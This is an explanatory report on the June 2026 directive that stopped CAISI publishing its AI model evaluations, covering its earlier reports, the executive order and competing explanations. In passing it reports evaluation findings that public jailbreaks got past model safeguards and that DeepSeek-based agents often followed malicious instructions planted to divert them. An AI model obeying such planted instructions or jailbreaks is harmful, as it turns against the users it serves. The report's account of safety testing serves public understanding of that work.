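# Reactions to the June 2026 order that stopped CAISI publishing its AI model evaluations

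## What CAISI published and what it was told to stop

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main unit for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI runs structured tests, called model evaluations, on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. These tests measure how good the models are at tasks such as hacking or biological research, and how well their safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. CAISI has no power over the companies whose models it tests. American developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI also tests Chinese models that anyone can download.

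On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, an instruction this report calls the June directive. The news came a week after President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury and two security agencies the lead in a new, classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. Researchers, AI developers, members of Congress and the press then argued over how much of the government's testing the public should see. CAISI had not been publishing very much before the directive, which limits what the directive took away.

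### From safety institute to CAISI

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department set up CAISI in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute reached its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release.

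In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and made it the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. CIO Dive quoted him complaining that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security". The unit kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes. In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name adopts Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The unit is called CAISI below because that was its name when the directive arrived.

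On 5 May 2026, five weeks before the Journal's report, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Five of the largest American developers were then taking part, all voluntarily. No statute sets out CAISI's duties or requires anyone to act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* made this weakness central to its account of the unit in July.

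### How an evaluation runs, from access to report

An evaluation under one of these agreements starts when the developer gives CAISI's staff access to an unreleased model. Often the developer supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse to write an attack on a computer system, which reveals very little about how well it could write one. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

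Two reports from late 2024, which the US institute wrote with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), show what happens next. For the first, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the testers asked the model questions and graded the answers, mostly using another model whose grading a person checked. They also ran it as an agent, giving it a task and a set of software tools and letting it work step by step until it finished or ran out of steps. Scientists watched it work and probed its limits. Other specialists tried to write jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The testers then ran older or rival models through the same tests, because a score on a hacking exercise means little without another score to compare it with.

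Anthropic received the results before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the public report appeared four weeks after the release, on 19 November. The second report, on OpenAI's o1, appeared 13 days after that model's release. So even when the system was at its most open, the developer learned the results in time to act on them before release, but the public learned them only afterwards. Publication let outsiders check the developer and the testers.

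Private testing can work without published evaluations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its defences. CAISI published no model evaluation of its own on those tests, and outsiders know about them only from Anthropic, the company whose systems were tested.

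### The five reports before June 2026

Before the directive CAISI and its predecessor had made five model evaluations public. They covered seven models from four developers.

| Published | Developer | Models | Timing of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic (US) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release, with UK AISI |
| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI (US) | o1 | Before release, with UK AISI |
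| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek (China) | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | After release |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2 Thinking | After release |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro | After release |

In early December 2026, NIST's web page of CAISI news items showed no other model evaluation from before June. The page is an imperfect check because it had no recognisable entry for the Kimi report. The other identifiable items from those months were agreements, requests for comment, and papers on testing methods.

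The two reports from 2024 are the only ones about American models. The US institute found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best comparison model. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the version of the model's safeguards that the institute tested. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the same 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved. Both reports call their findings preliminary, and the o1 report adds that the version tested had trouble using tools, so a better-tuned one might have scored higher.

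Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, helped with the cyber tests of o1 in these early reports. The security agencies were therefore involved in this work eighteen months before the executive order put them in charge of a process of their own. Testers were also already deciding subject by subject what to publish. UK AISI withheld its biology results from both reports, while the US institute published a summary of its own.

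After December 2024, every published evaluation concerned a Chinese model. This followed instructions in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to "as appropriate, publish evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China" for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points, as quoted in a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. CAISI did not need the developers' consent for these evaluations. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud processors.

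The first evaluation under that instruction compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Publication clearly suited the administration at that point, and Lutnick used the occasion to declare that "American AI dominates".

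Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came next. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones, and found that it echoed about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. (The report dates from December 2025, so only the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation belongs to the weeks just before the directive.)

The V4 Pro report is the most technical of the five and the best illustration of what a government tester can add to a developer's own figures. CAISI combined the results from many benchmarks with a method adapted from the scoring of school examinations, item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and supposes that the model solves the task with probability

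pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties that best explained the observed successes and failures, then put ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The gap of 460 points between the first and the last means that GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times V4 Pro's odds on any one task.

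DeepSeek's figures had put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The difference came from benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not include, among them PortBench, a non-public software test that CAISI had built. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw any results. It also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

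These reports on Chinese models also included scores for American ones for comparison. In the V4 Pro evaluation, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%. By mid-2026 such comparisons were the only measurements of American models that CAISI published, and they covered models already on the market. CAISI said in the V4 Pro report that it planned to publish a fuller account of its method "in the near future", as well as a description of PortBench. The Journal's story appeared less than six weeks after that report.

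### How much of the "more than 40" the public could read

NIST wrote in its announcement of 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on advanced models "that remain unreleased". Critics of the directive could use this figure to show how much testing the public doesn't see.

The five published reports make up at most one in eight of that total. The true share is probably lower, because the total is for "such" evaluations, and the preceding sentence describes what the agreements with frontier developers allow: government evaluation of models before release, testing afterwards, and other research. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has announced an agreement with CAISI. If the total covers only work under the agreements, the public could read reports on two of the 40 or more evaluations, about one in twenty, and both reports were already more than sixteen months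 old. Counting models instead of reports raises the share to seven in 40, but that includes the Chinese models. NIST published no list of the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell which count is right.

CAISI published no evaluation devoted to an American model from January 2025 through May 2026, although by its own account it was testing them regularly. Some of this has an innocent explanation. A report on a model that its developer never released would disclose a commercial secret, and a test of an early version may reveal little about the product that customers eventually use. Neither point explains why CAISI published no such evaluations at all during that period.

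On 11 May the Commerce Department's page announcing the three new agreements returned an error message, and the link later led to CAISI's general website, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained the removal. So official information about CAISI's work was already getting scarcer a month before the directive became known, though there is no evidence that the same people ordered the removal and the directive.

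### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government networks. Section 3 is the part that matters for CAISI, although it doesn't mention CAISI by name.

Section 3 gives three officials 60 days, which ended on 1 August, to build two things. The officials are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who heads the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), and the Commerce Secretary acting through the director of NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is therefore consulted but has no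 authority over the process. A rejected draft from May did not include the Commerce Secretary even in the consultation, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of that draft with the signed order.

Officials must first build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term in any other way, such as by computing power, company or score. Because the order mentions only cyber capabilities, its text would not cover a model with alarming skill in biology but modest skill in hacking. The 2024 tests covered both biology and cyber capabilities.

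The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model in progress counts as covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, chosen jointly by the developer and the government, that get the model early with the aim of securing critical infrastructure. The order sets no interval between that limited release and the general one. Many summaries, including the law firm King & Spalding's client note *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), say instead that the 30 days come before public release. BGR Group reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in industry had wanted 14. A further clause rules out reading any of this as a licensing scheme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models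 remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

Two adjacent sentences leave doubt about who decides whether anyone outside government sees the classified results. Under the first, the three officials are to assess models and determine the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Under the second, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting others. In a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) took this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) took it to mean that the NSA director decides which models are covered.

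The law firm's reading fits the grammar better. "Determination" refers back to "determine", which applies to the threshold, while the phrase about sharing is an aside that names no decision-maker. On that reading, the three officials share results as they see fit, and the NSA director's formal power covers the designation of models. Budd's reading is still possible and may describe the practice well enough, since the NSA director helps run the process. On either reading, the people who may receive results are "developers and researchers", and the order makes no provision for telling the public.

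It also does not instruct CAISI to stop testing, classify its own work or withhold reports. King & Spalding's lawyers wrote on 3 June that at least part of the government's evaluation of AI would now "operate outside public view", but they meant the new classified process. A separate decision extended the secrecy to CAISI's existing reports.

### What is known of the June directive

Almost everything known about that decision comes from one newspaper article, Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", which the Wall Street Journal published on 9 June and which relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the fullest free account of the article, administration officials including Cairncross directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government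 put the executive order into effect. The decision came amid worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials also thought that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, an early sign of the dispute between ONCD and the Commerce Department.

CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. It seems to have done so, at least at first. In July, two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before.

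No text of the directive is public, and none of the accounts quotes one. It is not known whether officials put the instruction in writing, what day they gave it, or who besides Cairncross was involved. Members of Congress seem to have had no better information. Budd's 26 June letter to the White House referred to "reports" of the instruction and cited the Journal. Khanna still relied on "public reporting" when he wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and asked for the justification. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the story in its statement to the Journal, which Gizmodo reproduces. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contribute.

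The accounts also differ over how long the instruction was meant to last. Gizmodo's retelling describes a "pause" tied to the implementation of the order, though the article's summary says "stop publishing". *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) and Budd's letter both describe a stop and mention no end. The "pause" version deserves more weight because the link to implementation is a detail that the others lack and that a hurried writer could easily omit. No account gives a date or a condition for lifting the pause. If "implementation" meant the 60-day deadline in Section 3, the pause could have ended in early August; if it meant running a classified testing process, which the order tells agencies to "develop and maintain", the pause could continue indefinitely.

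The directive's scope is just as uncertain. Hsiao refers to reports on "the capabilities of leading AI models", Budd to findings on frontier models, and Gizmodo to model reviews in general. None of them mentions an exception for Chinese models, although all three evaluations CAISI had published under its own name were about Chinese models, and the president's Action Plan had instructed it to publish such work "as appropriate". That qualifier leaves room for a halt, so the two instructions do not flatly contradict each other. If the directive covered all models, it suspended a task the White House had set less than a year earlier. If it covered only American models, it stopped a kind of report CAISI had not issued since December 2024. CAISI resumed publishing reports on Chinese models in July 2026.

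## The administration's case for keeping results inside government

No official has publicly confirmed or defended the June directive. The case for it rests on general White House statements, the wording of the executive order and worries that unnamed officials described to reporters. Together they support a reasonable argument for withholding some results for a time. They don't explain everything officials did that spring, some of which stemmed from a dispute over which agency should lead the testing.

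### What officials said on the record

Liz Huston's remark to the Journal about a "whole-of-government effort" is the closest thing to an official reply. She gave Axios a longer version for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (12 June 2026), which noted CAISI's absence from the order. She added that the whole administration was "working closely together" to strengthen cyber and national security, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI. She did not mention CAISI or its reports. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer Axios' questions about CAISI's lack of a role.

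On a generous reading, Huston was saying that many agencies work on AI, so no single one should speak for the government. The executive order similarly finds that new AI capabilities "require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). That is a reason to coordinate what agencies publish, but it is a reason to stop CAISI publishing only if something in its reports is dangerous or likely to conflict with another agency's findings. No official has said on the record that this is the case.

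The senior officials involved have said little about the order. Cairncross gave his general view in February, when he said the internet's designers had optimised it for commerce and ease of use and "security wasn't built into that ground level", according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). He wanted to avoid repeating the mistake with AI. In August he promoted American open-source models at a conference in Las Vegas. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026), but he was talking about funding. Neither Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nor Lutnick is known to have commented on the order. When the Associated Press sent specific questions about CAISI in the autumn, the White House replied with a general statement about American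 leadership, ABC News reported.

### The security argument

The Journal's unnamed sources linked the directive to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The fear about cyberattacks had a clear basis. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, across the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations that would look for such flaws, then released a public version with extra guardrails in the week of the Journal's story.

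Officials also acted on the fear even though doing so harmed an American company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) recounts that Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that same week, and that the dispute led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. The directive may have had other motives, but officials did not invent the alarm about foreign access to these models to silence CAISI.

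Getting from that alarm to a halt in publication takes several more steps, and officials have not supplied most of them. The fullest version of the argument runs like this:

1. Some frontier models can help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. (Reported from unnamed sources.)
2. A detailed test result can show an adversary which model to steal or misuse, and for what purpose. (Reconstructed.)
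3. Published tests can reveal what the government is able to measure and what it misses. (Reconstructed.)
4. Separate agencies testing the same model may reach conflicting verdicts, so the government should rely on one classified process. (Partly stated: the order and Huston call for coordination, but neither applies the point to CAISI's reports.)
5. CAISI should therefore hold back its reports while the new process takes shape. (Reported from unnamed sources, as an instruction rather than as a conclusion.)

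CAISI often tests models with weakened safeguards, which strengthens the worry about theft. Someone who holds a model's parameters can strip out its safeguards, so these results show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, which is much more than an ordinary customer can do. Comparisons also show how models rank. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, showed GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.6 on difficult hacking challenges. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, the order's stated aims include protecting American technology from foreign adversaries.

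But Anthropic had publicly explained that it was holding Mythos back because of its hacking abilities, so a foreign intelligence service did not need CAISI to learn that the model was worth stealing. The argument applies better to details that a developer has not disclosed, such as that a model with ordinary overall scores is unusually good at attacking one kind of industrial equipment.

The worry about revealing the government's methods has similar limits. A foreign laboratory that knows how American testers work can judge what they would miss, and a developer can train a model to do well on a familiar test. The stakes are higher when the tester is an intelligence agency, because a score on a task modelled on a real operation could hint at what the agency can do. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported in May that the NSA, which breaks into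 foreign networks as well as defending American ones, had been testing Mythos. This concern applies less to CAISI's usual benchmarks, and CAISI had already found a way to protect its own most sensitive material by publishing DeepSeek's results on PortBench without releasing the test.

The case for a single process is that CAISI's results could conflict with the classified ones or help reveal the threshold behind them. If CAISI published a middling hacking score for a model that the classified process had designated a "covered frontier model", developers would wonder which finding to believe. If several designations became known, an outsider could also compare them with CAISI's scores and estimate the secret threshold, even though each report was harmless by itself. This is probably the best reason for putting CAISI's publications under the same control as the classified results.

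This argument covers only part of CAISI's work, though. The order's process measures cyber abilities, so a CAISI report on biology could not contradict a classified verdict. Neither could a report on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, because the White House left open-weight models out of the voluntary testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

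A defender of the directive could still argue for withholding every report. If CAISI published only reassuring results, adversaries could infer from a missing report that the testers had found something alarming. Withholding every report prevents that inference. This argument is also a reconstruction, but it resembles the reasoning of agencies that refuse to confirm or deny anything about a subject. It would be stronger if CAISI had been publishing regularly on American models. CAISI had published no evaluation devoted to one since December 2024, so adversaries already could infer nothing from a missing report.

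Officials have come closest to stating a principle on a related matter, in September. ONCD, Cairncross' office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior administration official who said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

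The request concerned models, but its reasoning that weaknesses should be found and repaired before sharing applies easily to the results covered by the directive. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, keeping the details private until a fix is ready. By that reasoning, the government should delay a report for as long as the repairs take and then release it, so the argument supports a pause much better than a permanent halt.

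### Support from outside the administration

No researcher, company or member of Congress is known to have endorsed the halt on publication. Several people supported a larger role for the intelligence agencies in testing, but that is a separate question from who may read the results.

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, wrote in May that an evaluation centre within the intelligence community made "a lot of sense" because of the expertise there. He also argued in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) that the intelligence agencies should not own the work entirely, since biological and chemical risks are not the NSA's speciality. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference that month that it "would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, but he wanted the Commerce Department involved too. Both men commented before the directive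 was issued, so their remarks cannot be read as support for it.

Senator Budd, a Republican, accepted most of the administration's security premises in a June letter written after the order. He called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt the data that models learn from. But he still asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

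### The contest over who leads testing

The rival explanation is that the White House was settling a dispute between two parts of the administration that were preparing to lead the same kind of work. ONCD was already drafting a security framework for AI in February, two months before Mythos alarmed Washington. By late April the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In early May ONCD was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

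Commerce was the first to act publicly, announcing CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it expand its work "in the public interest at a critical moment". CAISI took the announcement down on 8 May, three days before Reuters reported that the link was dead.

Accounts from unnamed sources all link the removal to the White House. According to Uren, The Washington Post attributed it to "sensitivity" there. The Next Web reports that CAISI's staff were told to remove the page but were not given a reason. A person familiar with the matter told Axios in June that the instruction came while the White House was working out its executive order.

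The announcement contained no test results, though it did disclose that developers often hand over models with weakened safeguards. A security official might have preferred to keep that quiet, but taking the page down after three days of news coverage could not make it secret again. More likely, the White House did not want Commerce to claim the lead in testing before the president had decided who should have it. That may be ordinary message discipline before a major order and does not necessarily imply hostility to CAISI.

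The quarrel reached the press on 11 May, when *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in the Washington Post, described a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. ONCD had proposed a large evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would come to see safety testing as a weapon.

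Trump then cancelled the signing of a draft order on 21 May, saying it "could dull America's edge". The Next Web reports that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate, but BGR Group found that it left Commerce out altogether. BGR's account is safer to rely on because BGR compared the draft with the signed order, unless the two accounts describe different versions of the draft.

ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of the order that Trump signed on 2 June, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Journal called the order a win for Bessent and Cairncross, who heads ONCD. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order had handed CAISI's existing work to a new group. ONCD gained no control of testing, which the order gave to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. But a week after the signing, Cairncross, whose office had done much to shape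 that arrangement, was among the officials who told CAISI, the unit already doing the work, to stop publishing. This sequence is the strongest evidence for the turf explanation.

Events over the following days make it harder to conclude that ONCD had defeated Commerce. By 18 June Cairncross and Bessent, the supposed joint winners, were at odds. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Huston responded with a statement that again described both men, by name, as "working closely together". Commerce had lost the formal lead on cyber testing but kept its influence over AI policy. Lutnick's standing had risen after he imposed the export controls on Anthropic, and Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington on CAISI's behalf.

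### What would separate the two explanations

Both explanations may be true, since an official can sincerely believe that a danger is grave and that his own office is the right one to handle it. The Post presented ONCD's proposed intelligence centre as a response to the fears about Mythos, in a passage reproduced on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Several kinds of evidence would help to show which motive determined what CAISI had to stop publishing.

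The directive's text would be the most direct evidence of its motive. If security was the main concern, the text should single out dangerous material, such as cyber and biology results on American models, and allow summaries or delayed release. If the motive was a dispute over authority, the order would more likely cover anything carrying CAISI's name, including harmless material like the announcement removed in May.

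CAISI's later publications are a weaker test of the security explanation. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the Journal's story. An exception for a model that anyone can download is consistent with that explanation. But Commerce and the security agencies may instead have settled a dispute by leaving Chinese models to Commerce and giving American ones to the agencies, or the White House may have liked publishing unflattering reports on Chinese competitors.

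It would also help to know how officials treated others with similar information. If a hacking score is dangerous when CAISI publishes it, it is equally dangerous in a developer's system card (the company's own report on its model), so officials worried about security should have asked companies to remove such scores. If ONCD or the NSA published comparable results under their own names, that would instead suggest a contest for control. So would excluding CAISI's specialists from the classified process, since the agreements with developers already allowed CAISI to test in classified settings. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA had taken a key role in the new testing programme by late August, but CAISI's share of that work was not public.

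The correspondence between ONCD and Commerce from May and June could settle much of this, but ONCD has resisted disclosing records on a closely related matter, the voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for those records and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but ONCD later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

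## Researchers' case for public results

The researchers who responded in the days after 9 June raised different objections. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, thought the security agencies should be involved in testing, but warned that secrecy would leave fewer people checking the science. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs a nonprofit promoting independent audits of AI companies, said the White House and CAISI must work together. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, wanted industry leaders to object to the president directly.

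Hammond's advice was realistic about who had influence. According to Transformer, the fate of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month depended on a struggle among people the president listened to, including several business leaders. But if companies have to lobby to restore publication, the public's access to the test results will depend on the goodwill of the firms being tested.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, criticised the executive order and the export controls on Anthropic in a 13 June essay, *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*. The essay did not mention CAISI, though it is easy to mistake for a response to the directive. Marcus welcomed the executive order's testing before release but thought it too weak, because companies could ignore it and it dealt mainly with cybersecurity. He saw the export controls as panic. Amazon had shown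 officials that Fable could be jailbroken, and Marcus pointed out that essentially every large language model can be.

The US institute's 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made much the same point about jailbreaks. But Marcus's complaint is about officials who don't listen to testers, so it does little to support the case for publication. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, according to Transformer. Officials didn't need a public report to learn the results from their own testers, and the results had little influence on what happened.

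### What the research and campaign groups said

The groups' longer statements from these months are mostly about related decisions. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gave the directive one neutral sentence and treated it as part of a shift of AI testing towards the security agencies. *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that CSET's Mina Narayanan contributed in July to a TechCrunch article on how little the public knew about the government's process for approving new models.

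The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the most detailed proposal four weeks before the directive, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), signed by its president, Brad Carson. The group praised Trump's reported plan to screen frontier models and asked for a public catalogue of evaluation methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and for material that could harm public safety. Under the proposal, Congress would get periodic classified reports, there would be annual public reports, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could inspect the process. CAISI would have at least a technical advisory role. The group therefore supported both security screening and publication, and had already accepted the exceptions that a security official would ask for first.

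Carson raised the issue of secrecy again in August, after the White House decided not to publish the testing framework. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes him comparing AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors need to know how the government defines a violation. The comparison fits the framework, which is a set of rules, better than it fits CAISI's reports, because American bank examiners apply public rules but keep their findings on individual banks confidential.

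### Whether outsiders could check the science

Egan's objection is the strongest of the scientific ones, and CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why. CAISI gave each model a single ability score, assuming that tasks differ only in difficulty. A statistician could reasonably object that a model may be excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, so a single score would depend on how many tasks of each kind the testers included. The choice of tasks accounted for the gap between CAISI's verdict and DeepSeek's own. Readers could see the assumption and dispute it, which would have been impossible if CAISI had published only its verdict.

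NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has encouraged this sort of argument. NIST AI 800-3, a methods paper on the agency's list of CAISI news, recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. A classified team can also follow that advice, but only people with clearance could point out that it had chosen the wrong model.

Developers, other agencies and UK AISI do some checking of unpublished work, but a developer has much less reason to challenge a test that makes its model look safe than one that makes it look dangerous. Mistakes that make a model look safe matter most to the public, and an outside scientist has no commercial reason to leave them unchallenged.

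The directive took away less than the argument suggests. The argument depends on a steady supply of reports for scientists to examine, and CAISI had published only five. Even the V4 Pro report relied partly on PortBench, which outsiders could not inspect. The larger loss was of future information, because CAISI had promised to describe PortBench and to explain its own scoring method more fully.

CAISI kept issuing general guidance on methods, which is different from a report on a particular model. NIST lists a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person, as open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Scientists can use such a document to criticise how CAISI says tests should be run, but not to check whether CAISI ran a given test properly.

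Outsiders may be able to check CAISI's evaluations without CAISI publishing everything. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with data its owners can't hand over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two would study how to measure AI systems rigorously when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and gives national security as one possible reason. OpenMined's PySyft software lets a researcher send an analysis to the computer that holds the confidential material and get back only the approved result.

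If CAISI used this software, a university statistician could rerun the scoring of a classified test without seeing the questions. But the agreement covers research and does not set up any such outside review. Whoever holds the material still decides which results to release, so the software would help catch mistakes much more than concealment.

### What buyers and legislators lost

Another argument is that publication gives people a comparison made by someone with nothing to sell. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, written in May before the directive, described CAISI as an "early alert system" for the government and the public, and said its agreements gave some confidence that someone independent had checked companies' safety claims. Budd wrote in his June letter that open findings about flaws in DeepSeek's models help researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese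 platforms.

Budd's example, CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, is the best available. Businesses could learn from them that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack, which DeepSeek had little reason to advertise. They could also learn that V4 Pro was often cheaper to run, which DeepSeek's American competitors had little reason to mention.

CAISI's published reports focused on a few Chinese products, so a business choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI got little from them beyond the comparison scores. The buyers' argument wrongly assumes that the reports guided consumers through the whole market. ABC News drew a contrast with car safety, where government testers crash vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards. Critics could reasonably want a similar service for AI models, but the directive did not end one, because CAISI had never provided it.

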